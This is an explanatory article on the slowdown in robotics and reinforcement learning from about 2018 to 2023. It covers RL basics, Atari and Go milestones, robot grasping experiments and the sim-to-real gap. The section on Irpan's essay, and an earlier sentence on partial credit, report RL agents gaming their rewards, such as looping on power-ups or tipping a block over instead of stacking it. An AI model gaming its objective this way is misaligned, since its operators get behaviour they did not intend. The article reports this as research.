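# The "mini-winter" in robotics and reinforcement learning: its causes, the evidence for it, and whether it is ending

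## What a "winter" means, and how robots learn by trial and error

The "mini-winter" in robotics and reinforcement learning is an informal name for a loss of confidence that lasted from about 2018 to 2023. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the mid-2010s it produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and many researchers expected the same approach to give robots general skills. Progress on physical robots was much slower. Some laboratories closed their robotics teams, and skilled people moved to work on language models, the systems behind chatbots. By 2025 investors were putting record sums into robotics, and RL had a new use in training language models. People in both fields still disagree about whether the intervening years were really a "winter" and whether the trouble is over.

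Robotics and RL should be judged separately because they only partly overlap. Most factory robots use no RL, and RL's most famous successes involve no robots. A company that makes warehouse vehicles can do well while RL research stalls, and RL can recover in text and code while robots still handle objects clumsily.

### An informal label

The term "mini-winter" has no agreed definition and no known originator. People in these fields have more often described decline or stagnation, as the RL researcher Joseph Suarez does. One of the few to use the word "winter" was a podcast host in Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), who suggested to the researcher Ashvin Nair that there had been an "RL Winter". Nair, who did a doctorate on RL and robots at Berkeley from 2017 to 2022 and then left for OpenAI, partly agreed. Nair said academics had stayed excited throughout,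 but in hindsight few people use much of what they produced.

Opinion was just as divided at the time. Alex Irpan (2018), who worked on deep RL (RL in which a neural network chooses the actions or estimates their value), wrote that it "doesn't really work yet", though he believed that it could. That October the Boston company Rethink Robotics, which built robots to work alongside people, shut down after poor sales and a failed acquisition deal, and TechTalks' *What is the AI winter?* (2018) opened with the news. Others rejected the diagnosis. TWIML AI's *AI Rewind 2021* (2022), a conversation with Kamyar Azizzadenesheli of Purdue University, attributes the apparent slowing of RL to the constant attention on computer vision and language. That objection has some force, because a field can keep growing while its share of the attention shrinks, and people working in it find this hard to tell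 from a real slowdown.

### Earlier winters and lean years

The term "mini-winter" comes from "AI winter", which dates from 1984. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the Yale professor Drew McDermott introduced a panel by describing a worst case in which the US military's computing programme collapses, every start-up fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. McDermott noted that some people already called this the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how closely events matched this scenario.

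The boom of the 1980s rested on expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from specialists. The best known, XCON, configured computer orders for the manufacturer DEC, which claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But the rules needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had abandoned its self-driving land vehicle project at the end of 1987. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999, according to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *Between the Booms*.

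Popular histories add an earlier winter, from 1974 to 1980, and blame it on the mathematician James Lighthill's damning 1973 report to the British government's research council and on tighter military funding in the United States. Haigh disputes that it happened. His main evidence, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, is that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978. Society membership measures interest more than paid research, so money may still have been short, but the growth makes a general collapse hard to believe. Haigh suspects that the cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose members later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Accounts of a slump after 2018 call for the same caution, since many of the people who recall one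 worked at the most visible laboratories.

RL and robotics have also had lean years of their own. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, took a post at the University of Alberta in 2003 and continued working on RL there. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton recalls that time as "an AI winter". The conference figures are consistent with his account, since attendance did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

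For robotics the low point, at least as investors saw it, came later. Andra Keay, who has run the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics since 2011, found thirty companies at the first of its gatherings she attended, and about sixty in the area once she had mapped it. Foley's *From Punchline to Platform*, written by a lawyer and an investor who hosted a talk by Keay, reports that robotics had no venture industry at the time. Investors' standard reply was "Hardware is too hard." By 2015 Keay was tracking about $1 billion a year of venture investment worldwide, and she now thinks the true figure was perhaps double. These recollections come from people who stayed in the field and were later proved right, so they may make the period sound bleaker than it was. They still provide a baseline, since robotics could lose a good deal of funding after 2018 and have far more than it did in 2011.

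### Money, people, results and expectations

An AI winter here means a period when funding, interest and expectations for AI, or a branch of it, fall sharply after a boom. A mini-winter is a shorter and narrower one. Testing whether one took place requires tracking money, people, technical results and expectations separately, because they often diverge.

Money includes venture investment, company budgets and research grants. Totals for "robotics" can mislead because they include much more than general-purpose robots that learn. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Global Robotics Industry Funding Report 2025* finds record funding in 2024 and 2025, but it covers more than 17,500 companies over nearly two decades, in segments from logistics to healthcare and farming, and most of those categories have little to do with such robots. ABI Research's *Robotics VC Funding Rebounds in 2021*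 describes surgical robots and warehouse vehicles as among investors' favourites from 2019 to 2021. Total funding can also reach a record while the typical start-up has a hard time. *The rationality of irrational robotics investments*, a 2026 issue of a funding newsletter from Robots and Startups, describes favourable conditions for early-stage robotics companies from 2012 to 2020 and worse ones since, even as very large funds make a handful of very large deals.

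People can leave a field while its funding grows. News that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team came out in July 2021, the same year ABI Research saw venture funding for robotics rebound. The reverse may have happened in the 1970s, when grants at the leading laboratories were under pressure while the AI community nearly tripled in size. Universities respond especially slowly. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers after the bust of the 1980s, although grants became harder to win and there were fewer openings for students.

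Technical results are the hardest of the four to count. The number of papers is a poor substitute, because it depends mostly on how many researchers a field has and what their employers reward. A student who joins the field at the height of a boom will be publishing for another five years, so the number of papers can grow even as breakthroughs become rare. A field can also make technical progress during a slump. In the slump of the 1990s, as Haigh tells it, loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones, and by the early 2000s a company founded by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and former students had put millions of robot vacuum cleaners into homes.

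Expectations usually change first, but the evidence for them is the least reliable. Looking back on the 2010s, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the BBC in *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* that certain companies had somewhat overhyped AI's abilities. Other researchers interviewed, judging by the billions still going into the field, thought "winter" was the wrong word for what came next.

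### Control by equations

To judge technical results, it helps to know what a robot has to do to pick up a cup from a table. In the traditional approach engineers write down the geometry and physics and solve for the motion. Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning*, work through an arm with two joints and two links of equal length l, moving in a flat plane. If the joints stand at angles θ₁ and θ₂, the hand is at

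x = l cos θ₁ + l cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = l sin θ₁ + l sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The controller has to do the inverse calculation, finding the joint angles that put the hand at the cup's position. With more joints, or with obstacles in the way, there is often no exact formula for these angles, so the software must search for them numerically. The controller then needs a path to the cup and a feedback loop that measures how far the hand has strayed from the path and corrects it many times a second.

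This works very well where nothing unexpected happens, as on a production line, but it has several problems elsewhere. Separate modules find the cup in the camera image, plan the path and drive the motors, so an error in one, caused by a change of lighting for example, spreads to the rest. Friction and contact are hard to model accurately, and soft objects are even harder. Engineers may also have to rework several modules for a new task or a new arm. In *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning*, Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020) wanted robots to learn because homes are too varied for engineers to control as they do factories.

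### The learning loop

With RL, nobody writes equations for the arm. Engineers supply a way to score the outcome, and the software improves by repeated attempts.

Each attempt, called an episode, begins with an observation, for example a camera image and the current joint angles. A policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions, outputs a small movement of the joints. The arm moves, and the software receives a new observation and a reward, a single number that scores the step just taken. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 when the gripper has lifted the cup and 0 at every other step. The cycle repeats, perhaps several times a second, until the cup is in the air or time runs out. Someone then puts the cup back, and the next episode starts.

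At first the policy is close to random and the arm flails. Occasionally the arm grasps the cup by chance, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions leading up to that success more likely. Over many episodes, the arm starts to reach for the cup instead of flailing.

What the algorithm tries to increase is the return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

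Here rₜ is the reward at step t, n is the last step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number at least 0 and less than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a cup lifted at step 50 gives a return of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and one lifted at step 100 gives about 0.37, so the faster grasp scores higher. Capuano and colleagues describe 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 but only 10 when γ is 0.9, in which case lifting a cup at step 100 would add almost nothing to the return. Because the same policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, the goal is the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy might produce.

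The trouble is working out which actions deserve the credit. Pieter Abbeel, who applies deep RL to robots at Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM that in a typical game "you have to go through hundreds of actions before your score increases". The cup is no different, since the reward arrives only at the end. Many algorithms deal with this by estimating a value for each choice along the way. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write Q(s, a) for the return to expect after taking action a in situation s. The best achievable values obey a rule known as the Bellman equation:

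Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. This rule passes credit for lifting the cup back one step at a time, first to the closing of the gripper, then to the approach, then to the first movement of the shoulder.

Two complications make this harder on a robot than in theory. First, the policy determines what data the algorithm gets. If the arm always repeats its best grasp so far, it will never find a better one, so the software has to try some actions that look worse, and on a physical arm those can break things. Second, the reward takes skill to design. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else is easy to define, but an arm may move around for a very long time before earning it. Engineers can add partial credit for moving the gripper closer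 to the cup, but the arm may then learn to hover beside the cup and collect that credit without ever lifting the cup.

### Learning from examples, and practising in simulation

Imitation learning needs no reward and no random attempts by the robot. A person operates the arm, often by remote control, and picks up the cup many times while the software records each observation and the action that went with it. Training then adjusts the policy until it reproduces the person's action for a given observation. Recording demonstrations takes human time, however, and copying alone cannot discover a better grasp than the ones people showed, while RL in principle can. The two methods can also be combined. Capuano and colleagues describe systems that start from demonstrations, use RL on the physical robot while a person steps in to correct mistakes, and reach near-perfect success on difficult handling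 tasks in one to two hours.

Without that kind of help, RL needs a great many attempts. If each try at the cup takes twenty seconds, including the time to put it back, one arm running nonstop would need about 230 days to make a million attempts. An untrained policy may also drive the joints too fast or make the arm hit itself, which wears out the hardware and requires someone to keep watch.

A simulator, a program that computes how the arm and the cup would move, removes both problems. A virtual arm cannot break, the cup returns to its place instantly, and many copies can run at once. Orbik, Sun and colleagues (2023) compare RL in theory to training a pet with treats, but note that in practice it usually happens in a separate, simulated phase. AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, learned by playing against itself, and a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. But a simulator can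 only approximate the weight of a cup and the grip of rubber on its glaze. The loss of performance when a policy moves from simulation to a physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap.

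## 2013 to 2018: the deep reinforcement learning boom and its appetite for data

Deep RL first worked in games, which a computer can run exactly, quickly and almost for free. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon had already reached a superhuman level at backgammon by playing against itself, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to try a wide range of positions. Others showed that a neural network's value estimates could diverge instead of settling on an answer. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) recount in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that for years afterwards most RL researchers used simpler linear models.

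### Atari and Go

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought, trained a neural network on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s and 1980s. The network took in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated Q(s, a), the expected return, for each joystick action. At first the program chose actions at random. After a million frames it chose the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. The reward was the change in score, and nobody told the program the rules. With the same design and settings for every game, it beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven and an expert human player on three.

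The program, DQN (for deep Q-network), avoided divergence largely through experience replay. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting to whatever has just happened. DQN instead stored its last million frames and trained on random samples from them. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance fell severely without experience replay. By then DQN had beaten earlier methods on 43 of 49 games, and on more than half it reached over 75% of a professional tester's level. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall so that the ball bounced around behind it, a tactic that takes some foresight. A few games stayed difficult for years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL in games, dates success on the standard set of 57 to 2020.

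Go was a much larger problem, with about 250 legal moves per turn and games of about 150 turns. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the improved version beat the original in more than 80% of their games. A second network estimated who would win from a given position, and a search procedure used both networks to look ahead. The resulting program, AlphaGo, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

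*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. After about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A comparison network trained to copy human experts was better at predicting human moves but much worse at winning. Learning from self-play worked better than learning from human examples, but it used an enormous number of games. At an hour a game, two people playing nonstop would need about 560 years to play 4.9 million games.

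### Robot arms that gathered their own data

Google's roboticists applied the idea to physical machines while AlphaGo was still new. In *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience*, Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan (2016) noted that trial and error with deep networks had been key to the successes on Atari and Go, and proposed that robots could learn the same way if they pooled their attempts. They compared the data robots could collect with ImageNet, a set of more than 1.5 million labelled pictures used to train and test vision systems. They estimated that one robot could gather that many examples in a few years, and a group of robots in a few weeks. In their trials, robot arms that shared a network learned to pull open a door after a few hours of practice. An engineer still had to specify a detailed objective for each skill.

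The biggest early test was grasping objects. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, ran between 6 and 14 arms for two months and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts. People only switched the system on and changed the objects in the bins. The software labelled each attempt by checking whether the fingers had closed on something, then dropping whatever the gripper held and comparing pictures of the bin before and after the drop. A network learned to predict, from a camera image and a proposed movement, the chance that a grasp would succeed. The controller picked the most promising movement and reconsidered it two to five times a second. This was close to standard RL, but the network predicted the outcome of a single grasp and did not learn the value of a sequence of actions.

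On objects it had not seen before, the system failed in 20% of 100 attempts, compared with 69% for random grasping and 35% for a hand-engineered system. The last comparison is a little unfair, because the camera stood about a metre from the table and many practical systems mount it on the wrist. The effect of training data is more telling. In a harder test, where the arm had to clear a bin in 30 attempts, a network trained on roughly the first eighth of the data failed 47.5% of the time. A network trained on half the data failed 25% of the time, and one trained on all of it failed 17.5% of the time. Levine (2016), in *Deep Learning for Robots*, puts the total practice at about 3,000 robot-hours, or about 13 seconds per attempt.

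Two years later the same group tried full RL. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used seven arms to make 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot-hours over four months. The reward was 1 if the arm ended the episode holding an object above a certain height and 0 if not, with a small penalty for each step to encourage speed. Because this reward depended on the whole episode, the arm could learn movements that only helped later, such as pushing a block away from its neighbours before gripping it. *QT-Opt* succeeded in 96% of about 700 attempts on unfamiliar objects, against 78% for the 2016 method.

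The gap was much narrower when the arms had to empty a bin without anyone putting objects back. Over 30 attempts, QT-Opt succeeded 76% of the time and the older method 72%, partly because the last few objects were small and got stuck in corners. Still, this was one of the best demonstrations so far that RL could work on real hardware with only a camera and a simple reward. In *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Irpan and Pastor (2018) saw it as a strong step towards more general robot learning. They also observed that the bottleneck in robotics is usually collecting real data, not training time.

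Each new skill required collecting more data. MT-Opt, a 2021 successor that learned several tasks together, used more than 800,000 additional episodes on real robots. Google Research's *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* describes automating the collection as a large engineering effort and reusing data from different robots as an open problem.

### Why trial and error needs so much data

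Supervised learning, the usual method for image recognition, supplies the right answer with every training example. In RL there is only a score, and AlphaGo's self-play stage shows in a simple form how hard it is to learn from one. After a game, the training algorithm adjusted the network's weights w for every move the program had made:

change in w ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂w

Here p(a | s) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s. The derivative is the direction of change in the weights that makes the move more likely, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The update therefore makes every move in a won game more likely, including blunders, and every move in a lost game less likely. Good moves gain on bad ones only because they appear slightly more often in won games. A single game gives a very noisy estimate of how the weights should change, and averaging over a great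 many games reduces the noise.

Averaging out noise takes a robot a long time. Suppose one way of approaching a cup works 50% of the time and another works 52%. After n attempts at each, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.71/√n, so it takes about 5,000 attempts at each before a gap of two percentage points is twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. At 30 seconds an attempt, those 10,000 attempts take three and a half days. A learning algorithm adjusts many choices at once instead of running a separate trial for each, but it faces the same noise.

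Learning takes far more data when random behaviour almost never earns a reward. If a task needs 10 correct choices in a row, with 4 options each time, and gives a reward only at the end, random search succeeds on average once in 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) episodes. At 30 seconds per episode, one robot would need about a year per success on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would not succeed even once in a full year. An eleventh choice would raise the average to four years. Until the first success, every episode returns 0, so even an excellent algorithm has no reward signal to learn from.

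If the same robot got feedback after every choice, it would need about 4 tries to find each correct option and could then repeat it, for a total of around 40 episodes, or 20 minutes. The difference explains why engineers are so tempted to award partial credit. It also suggests that grasping from a full bin was unusually easy to learn by trial and error, since an arm moving at random will sometimes grasp an object but will not unload a dishwasher. In the 2016 experiment, completely random movements succeeded 10 to 30% of the time, depending on the objects, and the QT-Opt arms started with a hand-written routine that succeeded 15 to 30% of the time.

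Even plentiful data lose some value as the policy improves. An arm that has just learned to reach a door handle needs experience of turning it, and its early attempts contain almost none. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's actions, so they need fresh data after every update. Kalashnikov and colleagues ruled out such algorithms because it was impractical to keep collecting new grasps on a wide range of objects.

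Off-policy algorithms, which include DQN and QT-Opt, can reuse data from old attempts, but the network has to estimate the value of actions that the old policies never tried. Since the software then picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions whose value is overestimated. In the QT-Opt experiments, training on the 580,000 stored grasps alone produced a success rate of 87%. Another 28,000 grasps, collected with the policy as it trained, raised this to 96%. These added about 5% to the data and removed more than two-thirds of the failures, most likely because the arm tried the overestimated actions and the network could correct its estimates from the results.

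### Irpan's essay of February 2018

Irpan was working on robot learning at Google when he wrote his essay, four months before the QT-Opt results came out. The essay's best-known figures concern Atari games. Rainbow DQN, a 2017 program that combined several improvements to DQN, needed about 18 million frames per game to reach human level on the median of 57 games. At 60 frames a second, that is 83 hours of play, for games that most people pick up within minutes. This was still a big improvement on the previous record of 70 million frames, and the 2015 version of DQN had not reached the same level after 200 million.

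The comparison with people is imperfect because an adult playing Breakout already knows how balls bounce off walls, while the network starts from nothing. But a robot's network would start from nothing too. Tasks other than Atari games also required a lot of data. Simulated robots needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn simple movements, even though the software gave them the exact position and speed of every joint. A DeepMind project that taught simulated figures to run an obstacle course used 64 workers for over 100 hours. If each worker was one processor, as Irpan assumed, the total was over 6,400 CPU-hours.

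Older methods often did better than deep RL. Engineers had controlled similar simulated bodies in close to real time on 2012 hardware by planning each movement with the simulator's own physics, and a standard search algorithm easily outscored DQN on Atari. Irpan granted that these comparisons were unfair because the older methods could plan with a perfect model of the world and DQN could not. But that unfairness doesn't matter to someone who just wants a working robot. Boston Dynamics mostly used classical control, though many people thought its walking robots were products of RL.

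Much of the essay is about rewards that produced the wrong behaviour. In a boat-racing game, the program got points for hitting checkpoints and collecting power-ups, and it learned to keep collecting power-ups without finishing the race. A simulated arm that was supposed to stack one block on another got a reward based on the height of the first block's bottom face. It learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. Rewarding only a finished stack would have prevented this, but such rewards are often too rare to learn from. The alternative is to keep adding terms to the reward and adjusting their weights until the robot behaves as intended, which Irpan found unfulfilling.

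Training can also fail when the reward is sound. It can end in a local optimum, a behaviour that beats every small variation of itself but falls well short of the best one. Irpan gives the example of a simulated two-legged runner that was rewarded for forward speed and ended up moving along on its back. He guesses that the policy first learned, through random movement, that falling forward earned more than standing still. It then learned that a hard push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. From there, sliding along upside down was easier to learn than standing up and running.

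Results also depended on luck. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Three of the ten runs failed on this very easy problem. "A 30% failure rate counts as working," he wrote. When a run fails, the researcher cannot tell whether the cause is a bug, a bad setting or bad luck without running it several more times, which multiplies an already large need for data. Irpan had expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took him six. Settings could matter just as much on real robot arms. In one set of QT-Opt tests that used only the camera image, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 cut the success rate from 53% to 28%. A factor of 0.7 gives an effective horizon of about three steps, while a grasp could take up to twenty.

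Irpan still wanted more people in the field. He thought that a robust RL system should in principle be good at almost anything, and that researchers would progress faster if they stopped rediscovering the same problems separately. The successes he listed shared features such as nearly unlimited experience, a simplified version of the task, or a reward that was hard to cheat. He saw several ways to make RL work elsewhere. Faster hardware would reduce the time lost to wasted attempts. A program could practise inside a learned model of the world, and skills from one task might speed up learning the next. RL could also be used only to refine a policy already trained on examples, as in the first AlphaGo. He planned to keep telling people that RL could not solve their problem, but that they should ask again in a few years.

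QT-Opt's success that June does not really contradict the essay. Grasping had a simple reward that was hard to cheat, a robot had a fair chance of succeeding by accident, and Google could afford to run seven arms for months. Irpan argued that few real problems have these advantages.

### How fast efficiency improved

The data requirements Irpan described were falling quickly. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, fixed a level of performance and tracked how many samples the best published method needed to reach it. On Atari, that number halved every 10 to 18 months. For simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the software supplied joint positions directly, and every 4 to 9 months when the policy learned from images. Improvement at this pace would soon matter on real hardware. If the year of practice in the ten-choice example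 halved every 12 months, it would fall to about 11 days after five years.

There are reasons to discount the trend somewhat. Dorner used the training curves that researchers chose to publish, and these probably favour good results. Progress was also uneven, with hardly any in 2016. The efficiency record on the full set of 57 Atari games was set in 2018 and still stood in 2020. Two of the most striking low-data results of 2019 essentially came from running Rainbow DQN with different settings. This means there was less conceptual progress than the curves suggest, but also that some of the waste Irpan described was avoidable. It had persisted because few people were trying to save data when frames were so easy to generate.

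The most ambitious projects were using more data. The largest training runs grew from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, or from 39 days of play to nearly 48 years. Dorner roughly estimates that about half of the progress in the best Atari scores came from using more samples.

Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that newer methods had dealt with most of Irpan's complaints. Programs could learn from stored data or from human preferences, they escaped local optima more often, and some coped with conditions they had not trained on. Tessler said that deep RL "works" if it finds good solutions consistently, and not just on lucky runs. By that standard the claim is plausible for simulated tasks. But Tessler gave part of the credit to "extreme rates of parallelism", which a laboratory with seven robot arms does not have. Tessler and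 Irpan disagree less than their titles suggest, since Irpan's main worry was about settings where experience is hard to collect.

By 2025, the best results on physical arms needed little practice. Capuano and colleagues report one to two hours, compared with months of data collection for QT-Opt. However, the newer systems learn one task at a time, and human demonstrations and corrections spare them most of the blind search. Sample efficiency is no longer the obstacle it was in 2018 for learning a single skill with human help. Learning a new skill from nothing on a physical robot still takes a lot of practice, for the reasons in the ten-choice example.

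### Why gains on games did not carry over to robots

The simplest reason is speed. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, trained on 20 billion Atari frames in 12 hours, the equivalent of more than ten years of play. Adding computers lets a game program gather experience faster, but a robot arm takes several seconds to attempt a grasp regardless of computing power. Fourteen arms collect fourteen times as much data as one, but someone has to buy and maintain them all. The arms also change with use. In the 2016 experiment, the grippers wore down unevenly over the months, so the arms were no longer quite identical by the end.

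An Atari emulator also keeps score and restarts the game by itself. Google had to build equivalents for its robot arms, using bins with sloping sides to keep objects out of the corners and a camera check after each drop. This was manageable for grasping because a dropped object falls back into the bin, ready for the next attempt. Many household tasks do not reset themselves. After a robot pours a glass of water, someone has to empty the glass, and a camera may not be able to tell whether any water spilled.

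DQN trained separately on each game it played, so it could exploit that game's quirks. Kalashnikov and colleagues, by contrast, thought the main challenge in robotic grasping was handling objects the arm had never seen, so they trained it on about 1,000 different ones. Even with a large dataset, Levine and colleagues warned that their 2016 system, which had practised only on flat surfaces, would probably do badly on shelves and would not transfer easily to a very different robot. A method that masters one fixed game with half the frames is more efficient, but a household robot mainly needs to learn each new task with little new data, which Atari results did not measure.

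Simulation promised a way round the cost of real practice, if the skills survived the move to a physical machine.

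## 2017 to 2026: training in simulation, where legs succeeded and hands lagged

Skills learned in simulation could fail immediately on a physical robot. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, in a simulator whose virtual motors responded instantly. When the physical robot ran this policy, its legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. The researchers then spent more than a week tuning a detailed engineering model of the motors, but the robot fell just as quickly with a policy trained using that model.

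### Where the gap comes from

The shaking probably came from delay. On ANYmal, a command passes through several layers of software and electronics before the motor responds, and a spring in each joint complicates the response. If a policy has been trained only with motors that respond instantly, its correction for a tilt arrives late on the real robot, so the robot overshoots, and the next correction is late too.

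Contact is even harder to simulate. Simulators usually treat objects as rigid and describe friction with a few numbers, but real rubber deforms, soil crumbles, and a wet floor may be more slippery in some places than in others. In a later essay on robot hands, Irpan (2019) wrote that there always seem to be more interactions between touching objects than the simulator models properly.

Sensors add errors of their own. Software can read the exact position of every simulated object, but on a real robot it has to estimate positions from noisy measurements. Rendered images also differ from photographs in lighting, colour and texture. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a network to judge the orientation of a Rubik's Cube from rendered images that all had the same look. Its average error was about 4 degrees on rendered images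 and about 129 degrees on real ones, close to the average of about 126 degrees for random guesses.

Small errors matter because they build up. Suppose each decision adds a fresh error δ to the robot's position, and the motion multiplies any existing error by a factor a. After n decisions the total error is

eₙ = δ(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

If a policy makes 50 decisions a second, δ is 0.1 millimetres, and feedback shrinks existing errors by a tenth each time (a = 0.9), the total error never exceeds 1 millimetre. If errors grow by a tenth instead (a = 1.1), the total reaches about 12 centimetres within a second. Gravity enlarges a legged robot's balance errors, so the policy's corrections have to shrink them faster than they grow. Late corrections can push a above 1. Once the robot is far from anything it practised in simulation, the network's output may be useless.

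### Ways to narrow it

The most direct remedy, called system identification, is to send the same commands to the real robot and the simulated one, compare their movements, and adjust the simulator until they match. For an earlier project with its robot hand, OpenAI fitted 264 values this way, including the friction and stiffness of each joint. Hwangbo and colleagues call the approach cumbersome and often impossible.

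Domain randomization accepts that the simulator will be wrong and varies it during training. Let λ stand for the list of simulator settings, such as friction, masses and delays. At the start of each episode the software draws λ from a distribution P, typically a range for each setting. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_{λ∼P} [ E( G | π, λ ) ]

The inner term is the expected return in one version of the simulator, and the outer term averages it over all versions. If the ranges include the real robot, a policy that does well across them should also work on the robot. When Akkaya and colleagues varied the lighting, camera positions and textures in their rendered images, their vision network's error on real images fell from 129 degrees to under 8.

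Because the formula rewards average performance, it tends to produce cautious policies. On a floor with good grip, a robot might earn 10 points for running and 6 for walking. On a slippery floor, it earns 0 for running, because it falls, and 5 for walking. If half the simulated floors are slippery, running averages 5 points and walking 5.5, so the robot learns to walk. It then gives up 4 points on every real floor with good grip. If a tenth of the simulated floors are slippery, running averages 9 points and walking 5.9, so the robot learns to run. A policy with memory can reduce such losses by changing its gait after the first slip.

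Wider randomization ranges also lengthen training. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies on four fixed sets of ranges, and policies trained on wider ranges progressed more slowly. They suspect that if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, a policy would never learn because it would hardly ever earn a reward. Randomization also can't supply a force that the simulator leaves out. In Irpan's example, nobody could predict how two magnets move by varying friction and mass in a simulator without magnetism.

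Hwangbo and colleagues modelled the missing forces from data. They moved ANYmal's legs in varied patterns for less than four minutes, disturbed the robot by hand, and recorded over a million measurements from its 12 motors. They then trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque, or turning force, from its recent speeds and the recent differences between its commanded and actual positions. On the movements of trained policies, the network's average error was about 1 newton-metre, compared with 5.7 for a model that assumed perfect motors. They put this network inside the simulator, randomized the robot's masses and dimensions, and trained a new policy. This one walked on the physical robot and completed a five-minute test without falling.

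Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, found that ordinary RL failed on rough ground because useful rewards were too rare. They first trained a teacher policy with privileged information, which is available only in the simulator, such as the exact shape of the ground and which feet were touching it. The teacher learned quickly. Only a second policy, the student, ran on the physical robot. It learned to imitate the teacher using only what the real robot can measure, which is its joint angles and the motion of its body. The student also received a history of these measurements, because they change when a foot slips or catches on something.

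### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

The most ambitious test of randomization began in May 2017, when OpenAI set out to make a robot hand solve a Rubik's Cube. By OpenAI's account, a simulated hand solved the cube by July 2017. The physical hand could still only turn a solid block in July 2018, and it could not handle the cube until October 2019.

The robot was a five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand with 20 motor-driven joints. It sat in a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked the fingertips. A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, computed the sequence of moves. The RL policy had to carry them out by turning the top face 90 degrees or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. It earned a reward for getting closer to each goal and 5 points for reaching it, and it lost 20 points for dropping the cube.

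In the earlier work with the block, the team had spent months tuning the randomization ranges by hand. For the cube they automated this. Each simulator setting λᵢ had a range from φᵢᴸ to φᵢᴴ, and training began with both ends at the value measured on the real hand. Then the software repeated these steps:

1. Pick one setting, fix it at one end of its range, and draw all the others at random.
2. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
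3. After enough such runs, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outward by a fixed amount Δ. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inward by Δ.

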